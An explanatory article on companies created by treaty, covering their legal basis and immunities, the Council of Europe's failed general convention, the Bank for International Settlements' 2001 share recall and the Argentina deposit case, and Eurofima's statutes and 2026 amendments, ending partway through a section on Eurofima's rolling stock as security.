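# Companies created by treaty: the international public corporation as a legal form

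## What a company created by treaty is

A treaty company, which lawyers also call an international public corporation, is a company that two or more states agreed in a treaty to create or approve. Since 1930 states have used the form to run a bank, finance railway rolling stock, canalise a river and reprocess nuclear fuel. Many of these companies look like ordinary ones, with shareholders, a board, annual accounts and often an entry in a national commercial register.

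A company created by treaty differs from an ordinary share company in its legal basis. Swiss company law governs a share company founded in Switzerland, and the Swiss parliament can later change the rules on its capital or its directors' duties without asking the shareholders. When several governments create a company by treaty and place its seat in Switzerland, the parliament can still amend Swiss company law, but Switzerland has promised the other governments that the company will operate on the terms they agreed together. Those terms override Swiss law where the two differ, and no party to the treaty can change them alone.

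The states that create a company by treaty can change the terms on which it was set up if they act together. The Austrian international lawyer Seidl-Hohenveldern (1987), in *Corporations in and under International Law*, described them as masters of the treaty. He argued that, acting together, they may even disregard the amendment procedure in the company's own constitution, unless that procedure is mandatory under the national law that governs the company. He accepted that national constitutional law might be stricter about form. A treaty therefore protects each government from the others, but gives the company and anyone who deals with it much less protection from the governments acting together.

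Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary company law. Share capital is the money or property that owners put into a company in return for shares, which usually carry votes and a claim on profits. The statutes, which English lawyers call articles of association, are the company's constitution. They set its name, purpose, seat and capital, and establish who makes which decisions. Shareholders vote in the general meeting, which typically approves the accounts and appoints the board. The board directs the business between meetings. Governments usually negotiate a treaty company's statutes themselves and annex them to the treaty.

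The contracting states, meaning the parties to the treaty, are not always the shareholders. National railways, central banks or private firms may hold the shares instead, so a government can have rights over the company under the treaty without owning any of it. The host state, which treaty drafters tend to call the "seat state", is the state where the company has its registered office. Shareholders in an ordinary share company can lose only what they paid in. Lawyers dispute whether states that own a treaty company have the same protection when it cannot pay its debts. This question is called member liability.

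### Legal personality and the law that fills the gaps

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which makes it possible to own land, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Each legal system has its own rules about who has it. A company with personality in Belgian law can own a factory in Belgium. A body with personality in international law, the law that binds states to one another, can hold rights against governments under that law.

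A company that rests directly on a treaty comes into being when the treaty takes effect, as Motz (1952) explained to the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe in *Bringing to the notice of the Governments of Member States*. A company under national law is instead created when its founders sign, publish or register its deed.

Bodies created by treaty often need to act under both international and national law. Schröer's *Die Anwendung von Landesrecht auf völkerrechtliche Zweckverbände* (1965), a study of how national law applies to joint bodies of states, explains that only someone whom a legal order recognises can act with binding effect in it. Schröer ran the legal department of one such body, a Franco-German research institute. His main example was the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six states pooled those industries. Its treaty gave it legal capacity in every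 member state, so it was a single legal person recognised in all six. When it sued in a member state's court, for instance, it did not have to post the security for costs that courts could demand of foreign claimants. Its capacity was limited to its purpose, and Schröer noted that it could not have run a farm.

A company under national law can also have legal personality in international law, though Schröer thought such cases rare. He named the Bank for International Settlements and the nuclear fuel company Eurochemic. No clause in their founding texts declared their international personality, which followed from the fact that they held some rights and powers in international law.

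Some treaty companies are national companies that a treaty has modified. Schröer put the railway finance company Eurofima in this group. Others, such as Basel-Mulhouse Airport, are international bodies from the start. The distinction affects which law applies to questions the founding texts do not cover.

The treaty and the statutes often leave legal questions unanswered, because a company that buys equipment, borrows money and hires staff enters into far more kinds of legal relation than treaty negotiators can foresee. Schröer gave this as the reason why treaties for economic bodies tend to contain a subsidiary-law clause, while those for the United Nations or the Council of Europe do not. Such a clause applies the host state's law wherever the treaty and the statutes have no rule or do not depart from that law. Under Article 1 of Eurofima's statutes, the founding convention applies first,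 then the statutes, then the law of the host state.

If a supplier delivers faulty pumps to a company with such a clause, a lawyer looks first in the treaty and then in the statutes, finds nothing on the sale of goods, and applies the host state's law of sale. But if the host state's company law requires a shareholder vote to issue new shares and the statutes give that decision to the board, the statutes prevail.

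### Immunities and tax exemptions

States often give these companies protections that no ordinary company has. Immunity from suit means a national court may not hear a claim against the company. Immunity from execution means a creditor may not seize its bank accounts, buildings or machines, even after winning in court. States can grant either immunity without the other.

Motz defended protection from seizure as a guarantee that a public service would keep running. Some countries' administrative law already shielded the property of firms that ran public services under a state licence, and he wanted similar protection for firms working across borders. He also wanted an exception for judgments that did not endanger the firm's existence. If a company is immune from suit, there must be another way to settle claims against it, or an injured person has no way to seek a remedy. *Certain Proposals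 affecting the Economy of Europe* (Eccles, 1950), an earlier report to the same assembly, contained a draft convention that gave this task to a supervising office. If the stakes in a dispute with a private person were small, the office could waive the company's immunity and let a local court decide. Otherwise it could send the case to arbitration.

Tax exemptions keep the state that hosts a jointly owned company from profiting at its partners' expense. If France, Germany and Belgium each supply a third of a company's capital and Belgium then taxes the company, some of the French and German money ends up in the Belgian treasury. But an exemption also leaves the host state with public costs and no tax revenue from the company to set against them. The draft that Eccles presented tried to address both problems. Companies owned by states would pay no national taxes, but the office could levy its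 own charges, and at least 8 per cent of the proceeds would go to the countries where the companies produced. Motz justified exemption from customs duties differently, arguing that cross-border works carried unusually high risks.

A state applies its tax, safety, building and labour rules, which lawyers might call territorial regulatory law, to everyone on its territory. In principle a treaty company has to obey all of these rules except where the state has exempted it.

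### Names and origins

Writers have never settled on one name. Seidl-Hohenveldern used "common inter-State enterprise", and cited the lawyer Ibrahim Shihata, who had preferred "international public ventures". Drück wrote a book in German on *Gemeinsame Unternehmen* (joint enterprises), which Schröer drew on. The Council of Europe tried "intra-European public undertakings" and, in French, *établissements publics communs*. These labels differ somewhat in scope. Seidl-Hohenveldern's includes a failed management school in Milan, which is hardly a company in the everyday sense.

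The form grew out of particular needs. The Bank for International Settlements and the Fonds Agraire, a fund that states set up in connection with land reforms in central Europe, both date from 1930. The fund's agreement already had a subsidiary-law clause. After the Second World War the needs more often involved infrastructure. France and Switzerland signed a convention in July 1949 to build and run an airport for Basel and Mulhouse, and plans to make the Moselle navigable raised a problem that company law could not solve. Motz observed that the canal required a single operator under the same rules on both sides of a border, which no one state could provide.

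### The Council of Europe's plan for a general convention

The Council of Europe tried to replace one-off treaties with a general rule. It was founded in 1949 as an organisation of European states, separate from what became the European Union. Its Consultative Assembly of parliamentarians could only make recommendations, and the Committee of Ministers, which represented the governments, made the decisions.

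The Assembly's economic committee proposed the idea of "European companies" in December 1949. Robert Schuman wrote on 4 May 1950 that the French government was interested, five days before France proposed the coal and steel pool. Eccles, the committee's British rapporteur, presented a draft convention that August. The case for it was that full economic union would take years and hurt workers and investors on the way, whereas a few companies under a special statute could form a free sector on top of Europe's divided economies, beginning with electricity and the search for oil.

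The draft was bold, especially on companies owned by governments. The founding states would sign a deed of partnership and deposit it with a European Companies' Office, and the deposit would incorporate the company under the law of every participating state at once. Private investors could contribute up to a quarter of the amount the states had subscribed. No state could requisition, expropriate or nationalise the company, and no partner could transfer its interest without a two-thirds vote of a board of governors.

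The Assembly did not ask this much of governments. The Council of Europe's *European Companies* (1950), the recommendation that followed the debate, endorsed jointly financed companies for public utilities, sent the question of privileges back for more study, and added that the best way forward was to reduce restrictions between European countries generally.

By the time Motz reported in September 1952, the plan had narrowed and would give European status only to private companies with a concession, that is, a state's permission to run a public service or carry out public works. The company also had to have a European element. This could be an important share of capital from investors or governments in other member states (the committee had considered a minimum of 30 per cent), work that crossed a border, or work within one country that mattered to others, such as a power station that exported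 electricity.

For a company that qualified, the treaty and its annexes would come first and a chosen national law second, unless the states preferred to put it wholly under one country's law. It could also receive any of several advantages:

- free transfer of capital, interest and dividends
- duty-free import of equipment
- entry for foreign staff
- some protection of its working assets against seizure
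- contracts that later legislation could not alter
- a single European court for disputes with the state that granted the concession, between the company and its partners, and among the states

Claimants such as suppliers and accident victims would still go to the ordinary courts. Motz reasoned that these claimants often lived far from the company's seat and had little money, and that their claims did not threaten its survival.

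States gave up very little. Only they could grant concessions. A company obtained its status through a special agreement between the states concerned, and every privilege needed their consent. The Office could investigate, mediate and recommend, and it could propose changes to privileges if circumstances shifted, but it could not bind anyone. Motz gave the example of a government that had admitted foreign workers during a labour shortage but might have good reason to stop once its own citizens were out of work. The convention did not cover treaty companies proper, which governments founded jointly, although they could have used the European court. Motz saw no urgent need to cover them, because states could write whatever they needed into each founding agreement.

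The Assembly's vote that month was lukewarm. Its resolution, the Council of Europe's *Bringing to the notice of the Governments of Member States preliminary proposals* (1952), asked ministers only to pass the proposals on, and told two of the Assembly's own committees to keep working on an "admittedly complex problem". The ministers passed the proposals on but did not approve the small research bureau that was to start negotiations for the first companies, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Reply of the Assembly to the Second Supplementary Report* (1953). The programme of work that the ministers sent the Assembly (Council of Europe, 1954) gave the subject two sentences, one of which asked for "specific proposals". A year later, the Council of Europe's *Draft opinion on the special message of the Committee of Ministers* (1955) listed that request among several that made the Assembly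 look like a "debating club", because the ministers had offered no policy of their own to discuss.

No general convention resulted, and the design was probably part of the reason. A government still had to negotiate a special agreement and consent to each privilege, so it gained little from a further treaty. Under the 1952 text, the general convention was also to follow only after states had created a first European company without it.

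The name "European Company" survived, but it now means a form that businesses can adopt under European Union law, without a treaty for each company. Kellerhals and Trüten trace this form, also called the Societas Europaea, back to the Council of Europe's work in 1952, though the link is loose. According to the encyclopedia entry *European Company (Societas Europaea)*, practitioners and academics proposed it in 1959, and the European Commission published a first draft in 1970, a full law for public limited companies in some 400 articles. Governments that wanted a joint company of their own still wrote a separate treaty for each one, as they did in the 1950s for Eurofima, the Moselle canal company and Eurochemic.

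## The Bank for International Settlements: a Swiss share company beyond Swiss company law

The Bank for International Settlements is a bank for central banks, with its seat in Basel. Governments founded it in 1930 to manage Germany's reparations for the First World War under the Young Plan. That work ended long ago, and in 1969 the Bank deleted the article of its statutes that dealt with it. Its broader object, to promote cooperation between central banks, has been in the statutes from the start.

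Article 1 of the statutes describes the Bank as "a Company limited by shares". For seventy years private investors could own some of its shares, which traded in Paris and Zurich. Swiss company law hardly applies to the Bank, however. When the Bank took back the private investors' shares in 2001, they had to argue their case before a tribunal in The Hague that governments had designed for disputes about reparations.

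### A treaty, a charter and the statutes

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2002), the first of the tribunal's two decisions on the Bank's shares, traces the Bank's complicated legal basis to doubts among some of the governments in 1930. They doubted that a treaty could create a share company, or that other countries would recognise one. The governments therefore had Switzerland create the company, and fixed by treaty exactly what Switzerland would create.

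Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan concluded a convention with Switzerland at The Hague, dated 20 January 1930. It took effect on 26 February, as the UK Parliament's *International Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) records. In Article 1, Switzerland undertook to grant the Bank a Constituent Charter "having force of law", and the convention contained the charter's full text. The charter incorporated the Bank, gave it legal personality in Swiss law and included the statutes as an annex.

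The Bank received its charter when the Swiss parliament approved the convention and the government ratified it. Treaties are automatically part of Swiss law, so Switzerland passed no separate act to bring the charter into force.

Paragraph 5 of the charter does the most to separate the Bank from its host state, because it makes the statutes and their later amendments valid even if they conflict with "any present or future Swiss law". Switzerland also gave up the power to change the charter on its own. A newspaper summary of the planned charter, the Northern Advocate's *International Settlement* (1929), reported that the Swiss government "agrees not to repeal or amend the charter except by agreement" with the founding powers. The same summary described the Bank as "immune from control or confiscation in times of peace or war". Paragraph 6(c) exempts the Bank from "all taxes on the Bank's capital,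 reserves or profits", but leaves Switzerland free to tax Swiss residents other than the Bank.

In return, Switzerland obtained a promise that the other governments would not change the company's nature without its consent. The Swiss government told its parliament in February 1930 that this had been a condition of joining the convention. The statutes therefore contain two amendment procedures. The central banks can amend most articles by themselves, with a two-thirds vote of the board and a majority of the general meeting. Amending the twelve "reserved" articles, which cover matters such as the Bank's seat, objects, capital, voting rights, profits and the settlement of disputes, also requires a Swiss law that supplements the charter, and Switzerland promised not to pass one without the other governments' agreement. Amendments to the other articles must not conflict with the reserved ones.

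Swiss law can still govern formalities, such as the procedure at general meetings, where the founding texts leave room for it. But the tribunal held that the convention, charter and statutes form a largely self-contained system, and that general international law fills the gaps. Eurofima, by contrast, falls back on Swiss law under its subsidiary-law clause. The Basel commercial register lists the Bank as an international organisation with its own legal status.

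### Shares without votes

Owning shares in the Bank gave a right to dividends but no vote. The votes attached to each country's original block of shares belonged to that country's central bank, even if it had sold every share. The governors of the founding countries' central banks also had permanent seats on the board.

The drafters allowed public sales because some central banks could not buy shares in 1930, or would have found them a burden. Private investors came to hold all or part of the American, French and Belgian blocks. These shares were hard to sell, since a transfer needed the consent of both the Bank and the central bank of the country concerned. Holders had also paid only a quarter of each share's nominal value, and the Bank could demand the rest.

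### The headquarters agreement

For decades the Bank's position in Switzerland rested on the 1930 texts, a 1936 protocol on immunities, and practice. Switzerland and the Bank then set out the details in a headquarters agreement, the Swiss Federal Council's *Abkommen zwischen dem Schweizerischen Bundesrat und der Bank für Internationalen Zahlungsausgleich* (1987), which they amended in 2003. Under the agreement, Switzerland recognises the Bank's international legal personality and guarantees its independence, and Swiss officials may not enter the premises without the Bank's consent.

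The Bank is immune from suit, with three exceptions. It can waive immunity in a particular case. A party to a banking or financial contract with the Bank can sue it over that contract, unless arbitration applies. Anyone harmed by one of its vehicles can claim damages in court. Employees take their disputes to the Bank's own administrative tribunal. A furniture supplier with an unpaid bill, for example, has no banking contract and so cannot sue in a Swiss court. The agreement obliges the Bank to arrange a satisfactory way of settling such disputes.

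The agreement protects the Bank's depositors from execution more fully than it protects the Bank itself. A claimant who wins a final judgment under one of the exceptions can seize the Bank's own assets. But no one can seize money deposited with the Bank, claims against it, or its shares without the Bank's express prior consent.

The Bank pays no direct taxes to the federation, canton or commune, except on real estate, which is exempt only if the Bank both owns and uses it. It is also exempt from indirect taxes, although in 1987 the sales tax exemption covered only official purchases above 500 francs. It still pays charges for specific services. As an employer, it is not subject to Swiss law on old-age, disability and unemployment insurance.

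Switzerland bears no international responsibility for anything the Bank does or fails to do, and it may take precautions for its own security. The Bank must report its operations on the Swiss market to the Swiss National Bank. If Switzerland and the Bank cannot settle a dispute about the agreement by negotiation, either can take it to the tribunal in The Hague, or they can agree on a panel of three arbitrators.

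### Why the Bank recalled the private shares

The Bank had long wanted to be rid of its private shareholders. In 1936 the central bank governors decided unanimously to try to repurchase the French and Belgian shares, and an internal memorandum of that year warned that the general meeting could not deprive shareholders of their membership. In 1975 the Bank offered 3,100 francs a share to shareholders who wanted to leave, but few accepted.

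By 2000 private investors held 72,648 of the 529,165 shares, or 13.73 per cent. The Bank's secretariat had objected to them in a memorandum of November 1998, arguing that their interests limited the Bank's freedom to decide how to use its profits and that their presence had several times hampered negotiations with other countries over immunities and tax. Private investors did want larger dividends, whereas the board preferred to build up reserves for the Bank's public work.

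In September 2000 the board announced a plan to restrict shareholding to central banks. An extraordinary general meeting approved it unanimously on 8 January 2001 and added an Article 18A, which cancelled the private shares in return for 16,000 Swiss francs each. According to the board, this was 95 per cent above the market price of the American shares, 105 per cent above the Belgian price and 155 per cent above the French.

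The investment bank J.P. Morgan had arrived at this sum mainly by valuing the dividends a shareholder could expect. This method gives a low figure for a company that keeps most of its profits. J.P. Morgan had also calculated the Bank's net asset value (its assets minus its debts) at more than twice as much per share. It then took off 30 per cent because the shares had no votes and another 15 per cent because they were hard to sell, which brought the result much closer to 16,000 francs.

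Three shareholders went to arbitration. Horst Reineccius, who represented himself, accepted the recall but wanted a price based on the Bank's profits or its net assets, whichever was higher. First Eagle SoGen Funds, an investment company that said it owned 9,110 shares, wanted at least the full net asset value and put its loss at about $84 million. Only Pierre Mathieu, together with an equestrian society that owned one share, argued that the recall itself was illegal.

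### Why the recall was lawful

The tribunal first had to decide what kind of body the Bank was. First Eagle pointed out that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, unlike the Bank, have no private shareholders, and that the Bank did much the same business as commercial banks. The tribunal answered that any international organisation may need to do some commercial work, and that the Bank's profits served its public purpose. Its only reply on private shareholders, that First Eagle had assumed the point in dispute, was weak. Its stronger grounds were that governments had created the Bank by treaty and given it public international tasks, and that Switzerland, China and Mexico had recognised its international status. It concluded that the Bank was a "sui generis creation which is an international organization", meaning one of its own kind. In the 1960s Schröer had classed it as a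 company under national law that also had international personality.

The Bank also argued that it had used sovereign powers in recalling the shares, and that its shareholders were in a position like that of a state's own nationals. The tribunal rejected both arguments because international status does not make an organisation sovereign. The tribunal also refused Mathieu's request to apply Dutch and Swiss public policy. Paragraph 5 of the charter would have lost its purpose if basic principles of Swiss law could override the statutes.

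Mathieu mainly argued that the statutes allowed the Bank to amend its articles but not to add a new one, as it had with Article 18A. If the Bank could add articles at all, he said, it should have used the stricter procedure and obtained a Swiss law, because the founding governments had wanted to keep control. The tribunal found nothing in the text to support a distinction between changing an article and adding one. The Bank had also added articles under the ordinary procedure in 1969. As for control, the founding countries' central banks sat permanently on the board, and any amendment needed a two-thirds vote of the board.

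The result depended on which articles the drafters had reserved in 1930. They had reserved the rules on votes and capital, but not those on who could own shares. The tribunal held that the Bank did not need Switzerland's approval, although the Bank had informed Switzerland of its plan and Switzerland had not objected.

Mathieu also argued that the recall was an unlawful expropriation. The tribunal doubted that expropriation rules written for states applied to the Bank, but found that the recall would have satisfied them. The recall served the Bank's public functions, and it did not discriminate, because private shareholders and central banks had had different statuses since 1930. The rules also required proper compensation, and the Bank had agreed to pay whatever the tribunal ordered.

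### Why the price was too low

On price, each side might have expected to do better under the other's preferred law. The Bank relied heavily on international law. It argued that the shares should be valued at their market price, and noted that countries such as Canada, France, Norway and Spain had used market prices to buy out private shareholders in their central banks. The tribunal agreed that, in international practice, expropriated shares are generally valued at their market value. It said the Bank would have met the international standard, since it had paid almost double that value.

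But the tribunal would turn to general international law only if the founding texts did not settle the question, and it decided that they did. Article 13 gives all shares equal rights in profits and in any distribution of assets. The board and general meeting can decide how much profit to pay out, but if the Bank closes, its reserves must go to the shareholders. The tribunal inferred that each share carried an equal claim on the Bank's net assets, whether or not its holder could vote. It therefore excluded J.P. Morgan's deductions for lack of voting rights and poor marketability from the calculation.

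The tribunal had to infer this from the Bank's own conduct, because the statutes did not provide for a compulsory recall. In 1969 the Bank's staff had considered how to price new shares for central banks, rejected the market price as unreliable, and recommended net asset value with a discount of 30 per cent. The Bank had priced new shares on that basis ever since. None of the internal papers before the tribunal treated the market price as the right measure for a compulsory recall. The tribunal also asked why the Bank had paid twice the market price if it thought it owed only that, since banks "may not give money away without a proper legal basis".

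The tribunal accordingly set the price at net asset value less 30 per cent. The size of the discount is less well supported than the choice of method. The Bank's staff had suggested the figure in 1969 as an equitable allowance for what the Bank might lose if it had to close, and the tribunal found the Bank's consistent use of the discount the "most telling evidence" for it.

The second decision, the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2003), worked out the amount. J.P. Morgan had left out the Bank's buildings and their contents, which an expert valued at 168,094,000 francs.

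| Step | Swiss francs per share |
|---|---|
| Net asset value without real estate | 33,936.00 |
| Real estate | 317.66 |
| Total | 34,253.66 |
| Total less 30 per cent | 23,977.56 |
| Already paid | 16,000.00 |
| Still owed | 7,977.56 |

The Bank had promised to pay any increase to all its former private shareholders, so the decision cost it about 580 million francs before interest.

Neither the Bank's founding texts nor international law sets a rate of interest, so the tribunal applied the 5 per cent simple rate in the Swiss Code of Obligations. It chose the Swiss rate because the Bank had its seat in Switzerland and paid its dividends in Swiss francs, and added that using this rate did not subject the Bank to Swiss law.

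The Hague tribunal ordered First Eagle to repay the $587,413.49 that the Bank had spent defending an earlier suit in a federal court in New York. First Eagle had brought that suit although the Bank's statutes require shareholders to take disputes about the statutes' meaning to the tribunal. It had accepted the statutes by buying shares, as a notice on the share certificates stated. The repayment was small compared with the extra 73 million francs or so that First Eagle was due on 9,110 shares, but it would deter a small shareholder from trying the same thing.

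Shareholders who can go to only one tribunal must be able to afford it. The rules of 1930 made each side pay its own expenses and half of the tribunal's, which would have been ruinous for someone with a single share. The tribunal read those rules in light of *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), in which the European Court of Human Rights had linked the immunity of international organisations to fair access to justice. It made the Bank pay Mathieu's expenses but left First Eagle, a company with ample funds, to pay its own.

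Today only central banks can own shares in the Bank. According to an undated list by the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations, the Bank has 63 members, including the European Central Bank, and the 1987 agreement governs its position in Switzerland. The Bank is still structured internally as a company limited by shares, but Switzerland treats it as an international organisation.

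### Argentina's deposits

The immunity covering deposits has affected creditors who never dealt with the Bank. After Argentina stopped paying its debts, two Cayman Islands companies, NML Capital and EM Limited, won judgments against it in New York. In November 2009 they persuaded a Basel judge to freeze any assets that the Bank held for Argentina or its central bank, up to about 291 million francs for NML Capital and 741 million for EM Limited, plus interest.

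The creditors raised a serious objection to the Bank's immunity. They said that Argentina, after defaulting, had moved billions to the Bank through a central bank the government controlled, to keep state money away from bondholders. They argued that the immunity existed to let the Bank do its work, and should not be abused to shelter a debtor.

The Bank replied that it was an international organisation and that the headquarters agreement expressly protected money deposited with it. It refused to consent to the freeze, and the Swiss foreign ministry supported its reading of the agreement. The cantonal authority that supervised debt enforcement declared both orders void. On 12 July 2010 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the creditors' appeal (Omnilex, *arrest against biz funds blocked by immunity*, 2010).

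The court began with the wording, under which nobody could freeze deposits without the Bank's express prior consent. The Bank had given none. The creditors cited cases in which creditors had seized the wages of international organisations' staff with little disturbance to the organisations. The court rejected the comparison because accepting deposits from central banks was part of the Bank's purpose, and freezing billions of francs would disrupt its core work.

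The court did not decide whether Argentina had abused the Bank's immunity, holding that national courts should not answer that question. An organisation would lose its independence if it depended on national judges' views of which activities were necessary. The headquarters agreement left the prevention of abuse to the Bank and the Swiss authorities, with arbitration if they disagreed. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Immunity of International Organisations* (2026) gives the same general reason for such immunities, that organisations need them to carry out their mission independently.

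This answers the claim that the Bank did not need immunity for deposits, but it does not examine the charge of abuse. The Bank has an interest in reassuring its depositors, and an arbitration would require Switzerland to take up the creditors' case against an organisation it hosts. The court accepted, against the Bank's view, that the creditors could in principle invoke the right of access to a court under the European Convention on Human Rights. It also accepted that no independent body was open to them. But it relied on *Waite and Kennedy*, where the European Court had held that this right could not be used to force an international organisation to submit to national jurisdiction. The creditors could only ask the Swiss authorities to question the Bank's position.

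Creditors also asked the foreign ministry to press the Bank for its consent. The Federal Supreme Court held their appeal inadmissible (Omnilex, *inadmissibility of public law appeal on diplomatic intervention*). Argentina still owed the money, but its creditors would have to seek it outside the Bank.

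## Eurofima: a railway finance company whose statutes override Swiss law

Eurofima also has its seat in Basel, but Swiss company law matters much more to it than to the Bank for International Settlements. It is a share company, owned by European railways, that borrows money to finance locomotives, coaches and wagons. Fourteen governments approved the plan in a convention signed in Bern on 20 October 1955, and the railways founded the company the following year. The Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty series, published the convention with the original statutes and two protocols in *Verdrag nopens de oprichting van de „Eurofima"* (1956).

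Eurofima's founders took an ordinary Swiss share company and listed the few points on which it would differ from others, whereas the founders of the Bank had Switzerland issue a special charter.

### How the company works

The governments gave their reasons in the convention's preamble. Railways had to renew and modernise their rolling stock, and they had begun to standardise it. Standard wagons are easy to transfer from one country to another, which makes them good security for a lender.

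Eurofima has equipment built and then leases or sells it to a railway, which pays over a number of years. It borrows most of the money for this. Under the original statutes, a railway that owned no shares could also use the company if a shareholder guaranteed its payments.

The founding capital was 50 million Swiss francs, divided into 5,000 shares. The German and French railways took 26 per cent each, the Italian 14, the Belgian 11, the Swiss 8 and the Dutch 6. The railways of Luxembourg, Spain, Sweden and Yugoslavia took 2 per cent each, and those of Portugal, Austria, Denmark and Norway shared the last 1 per cent. Five railways paid for most of their shares with wagons, which the founders valued at 37.3 million francs in total. The shares they received for the wagons earned no dividend and turned into ordinary shares over ten years.

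Large railways had more weight at the general meeting, where votes depended on how much capital each railway held, than on the board. Every railway with at least 2 per cent of the capital could propose two directors, and each director had one vote. Luxembourg's railway therefore had as many votes on the board as Germany's, which owned thirteen times as many shares.

### Statutes first, Swiss law second

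Under Article 1 of the convention, the company is governed by its statutes. The law of the host state applies to matters the statutes don't cover, except where the convention departs from that law. Under Article 2, the statutes and any later amendments take effect even if they conflict with the host state's law.

Amending the original statutes, for example, required approval from holders of seven tenths of the share capital. If Swiss company law set a different majority, the statutes' figure would still apply. But the statutes had no rule on how a shareholder could challenge a decision of the general meeting in court, so Swiss law would apply there.

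The clause that falls back on Swiss law does not by itself make Eurofima a Swiss company, because treaties for bodies that are international from the start, such as Basel-Mulhouse Airport and the Franco-German institute at Saint-Louis, also fall back on national law. But the rest of the texts suggest that it is one. The governments only "approve" the founding of the company, which the railways had agreed among themselves. The statutes call it a share company, and Switzerland promised to take whatever steps were necessary to allow its formation.

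Read literally, Article 2 would let the railways escape any Swiss rule by writing a different one into Eurofima's statutes, and many amendments do not need Switzerland's consent. For example, if the general meeting adopted an article on staff working hours, it would override Swiss labour law. A court would probably resist this reading, because statutes normally deal with a company's own organisation, and because the governments would have had little reason to list the tax exemptions separately if the company could exempt itself. Swiss labour, building and safety rules apply to companies operating in Switzerland, and nothing in the convention releases Eurofima from them, so it is bound by them like any other company in Basel.

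Under Article 10, if a new law in Switzerland or another member country threatens to hamper the company, that country's government must consult the other member governments when one of them asks. The signatories agreed that this covers tax laws in particular. After consulting the others, the government can keep its law, provided the law does not breach another article.

### Who can change the statutes

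The general meeting adopts amendments, but under Article 2 the host state can block them on some subjects and the governments as a group can block them on others.

| Subject of the amendment | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Seat, purpose or duration of the company | Every government with a shareholder railway |
| Conditions for admitting a railway as a shareholder | Every government with a shareholder railway |
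| Special majorities at the general meeting | Every government with a shareholder railway |
| Equal votes for directors | Every government with a shareholder railway |
| The shareholders' guarantee of financing contracts | Every government with a shareholder railway |
| Increase or reduction of capital | Switzerland |
| Shareholders' voting rights | Switzerland |
| Composition of the board | Switzerland |
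| Distribution of profits | Switzerland |
| Anything else | No government |

Switzerland's own list covers matters on which company law usually protects creditors and small shareholders, which is probably why the host state wanted a say in them. Because the Swiss Federal Railways are a shareholder, Switzerland can also veto anything that requires the agreement of all the governments.

These vetoes do not depend on how many shares a country's railway holds. In 1955 the German railway could not block an amendment at the general meeting alone, but it could with the Dutch railway's help. Austria's railway held 10 of the 5,000 shares and had almost no influence there, but the Austrian government could veto a change in the company's purpose on its own. Opening a branch or agency also requires the agreement of every government with a shareholder railway.

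Governments agree to an amendment by not objecting. The company must report every amendment to Switzerland, which passes it on to the other governments without delay. An amendment on one of the listed subjects takes effect three months later unless a government whose consent is required has objected. A government that objects must consult the others if any of them asks, but they cannot outvote it.

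This procedure is much simpler than the one at the Bank for International Settlements, where changing a reserved article requires a new Swiss law. But it also allows a government to agree to an important change through inattention.

### The amendments of 2025 and 2026

Eurofima used this procedure to thoroughly revise its statutes. The process took 140 days, and EUROFIMA (2026) announced the result on 6 March 2026.

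| Date | Step | Days since the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2025 | An extraordinary general meeting approves the amendments | 0 |
| 10 November 2025 | The governments' review begins | 25 |
| 20 February 2026 | The review ends with no objection | 127 |
| 5 March 2026 | The Basel commercial register confirms the entry, and the new statutes take effect | 140 |

The company called it a three-month review, although it took 102 days. The Swiss foreign ministry then told the governments that nobody had objected and that the new statutes could come into force.

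Eurofima treated the amendments as taking effect when they were entered in the register. The convention does not mention a register, and provides only that amendments become applicable after three months without an objection. The extra step probably comes from Swiss company law, which applies where Eurofima's own rules are silent.

The revision removed the time limit on the company's existence and changed the company's purpose by widening the definition of railway equipment to include metros and trams. It also revised the voting requirements and the criteria for which railways are eligible. Any government with a shareholder railway could have vetoed these changes, and all 25 contracting states have at least one shareholder.

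Other amendments concerned the shares. Eurofima has had two classes of shares since a reform that took effect in 2018. Class A consists of the older shares and class B of those issued from 2018 onwards. The founders had used the same letters differently, for shares paid for in cash and in wagons. According to EUROFIMA's *Programme for the Issuance of Debt Instruments*, its March 2021 memorandum for bond investors, class A shares carried ten times as many votes as class B shares for the same paid-in amount. They also had a prior claim on the reserves built up by the end of 2017. The new statutes change the nominal value of both classes and provide for converting them into a single class in due course.

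### A treaty that lasts as long as the company

Eurofima's founders set its term at fifty years, and in 1984 the general meeting extended it by another fifty, to 2056. In March 2026 the term became unlimited. Under Article 12, the convention lasts as long as the company does, so the convention and the governments' duties under it, including their guarantees, no longer have an end date either.

A vote by railways, followed by 102 days without an objection from any government, extended a treaty between 25 states indefinitely. The convention did not require any state to sign or ratify the extension. This is defensible, because the governments accepted the two articles that allowed this when they joined, and each had a veto. But a government that would have hesitated to sign a permanent treaty was bound by one unless it objected within a fixed time.

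Leaving Eurofima is difficult. Under Article 13, a government can withdraw on three months' notice, but only once none of its country's railways is a shareholder. Under the original statutes, a railway that wanted to leave could normally sell its shares only to another shareholder, and needed the consent of the general meeting with seven tenths of the capital. A government that withdraws still guarantees the commitments its railways made while they were shareholders.

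In addition, Switzerland's withdrawal takes effect only once the company has moved its seat to another country, and every government with a shareholder railway must agree to the move. Without that agreement, Switzerland could have to keep hosting Eurofima for as long as the company exists.

Under Article 12, dissolving the company would also end the treaty. The original statutes let railways with seven tenths of the capital dissolve it without any government's consent, since dissolving the company does not amend its statutes. The liquidators could complete their work only if the company met all its obligations, notably to bondholders, manufacturers and the railways that leased equipment from it.

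Any European government can join Eurofima by notifying Switzerland, though one outside the European Conference of Ministers of Transport needed the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The German edition, *Abkommen über die Gründung der «Eurofima»* (1998), with later updates, lists ten governments that joined after the founders, from Turkey in March 1957 to the Czech Republic in July 2002. Montenegro followed in 2006. Most of these countries joined after communist rule ended in eastern Europe and Yugoslavia broke up.

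### Wagons as security

Eurofima depends on being able to recover its equipment from a railway that stops paying. Under Article 3, if a contract is governed by Swiss law, Eurofima remains the owner of the equipment until it has received the full price and does not have to register its ownership, unless the parties expressly agree otherwise.

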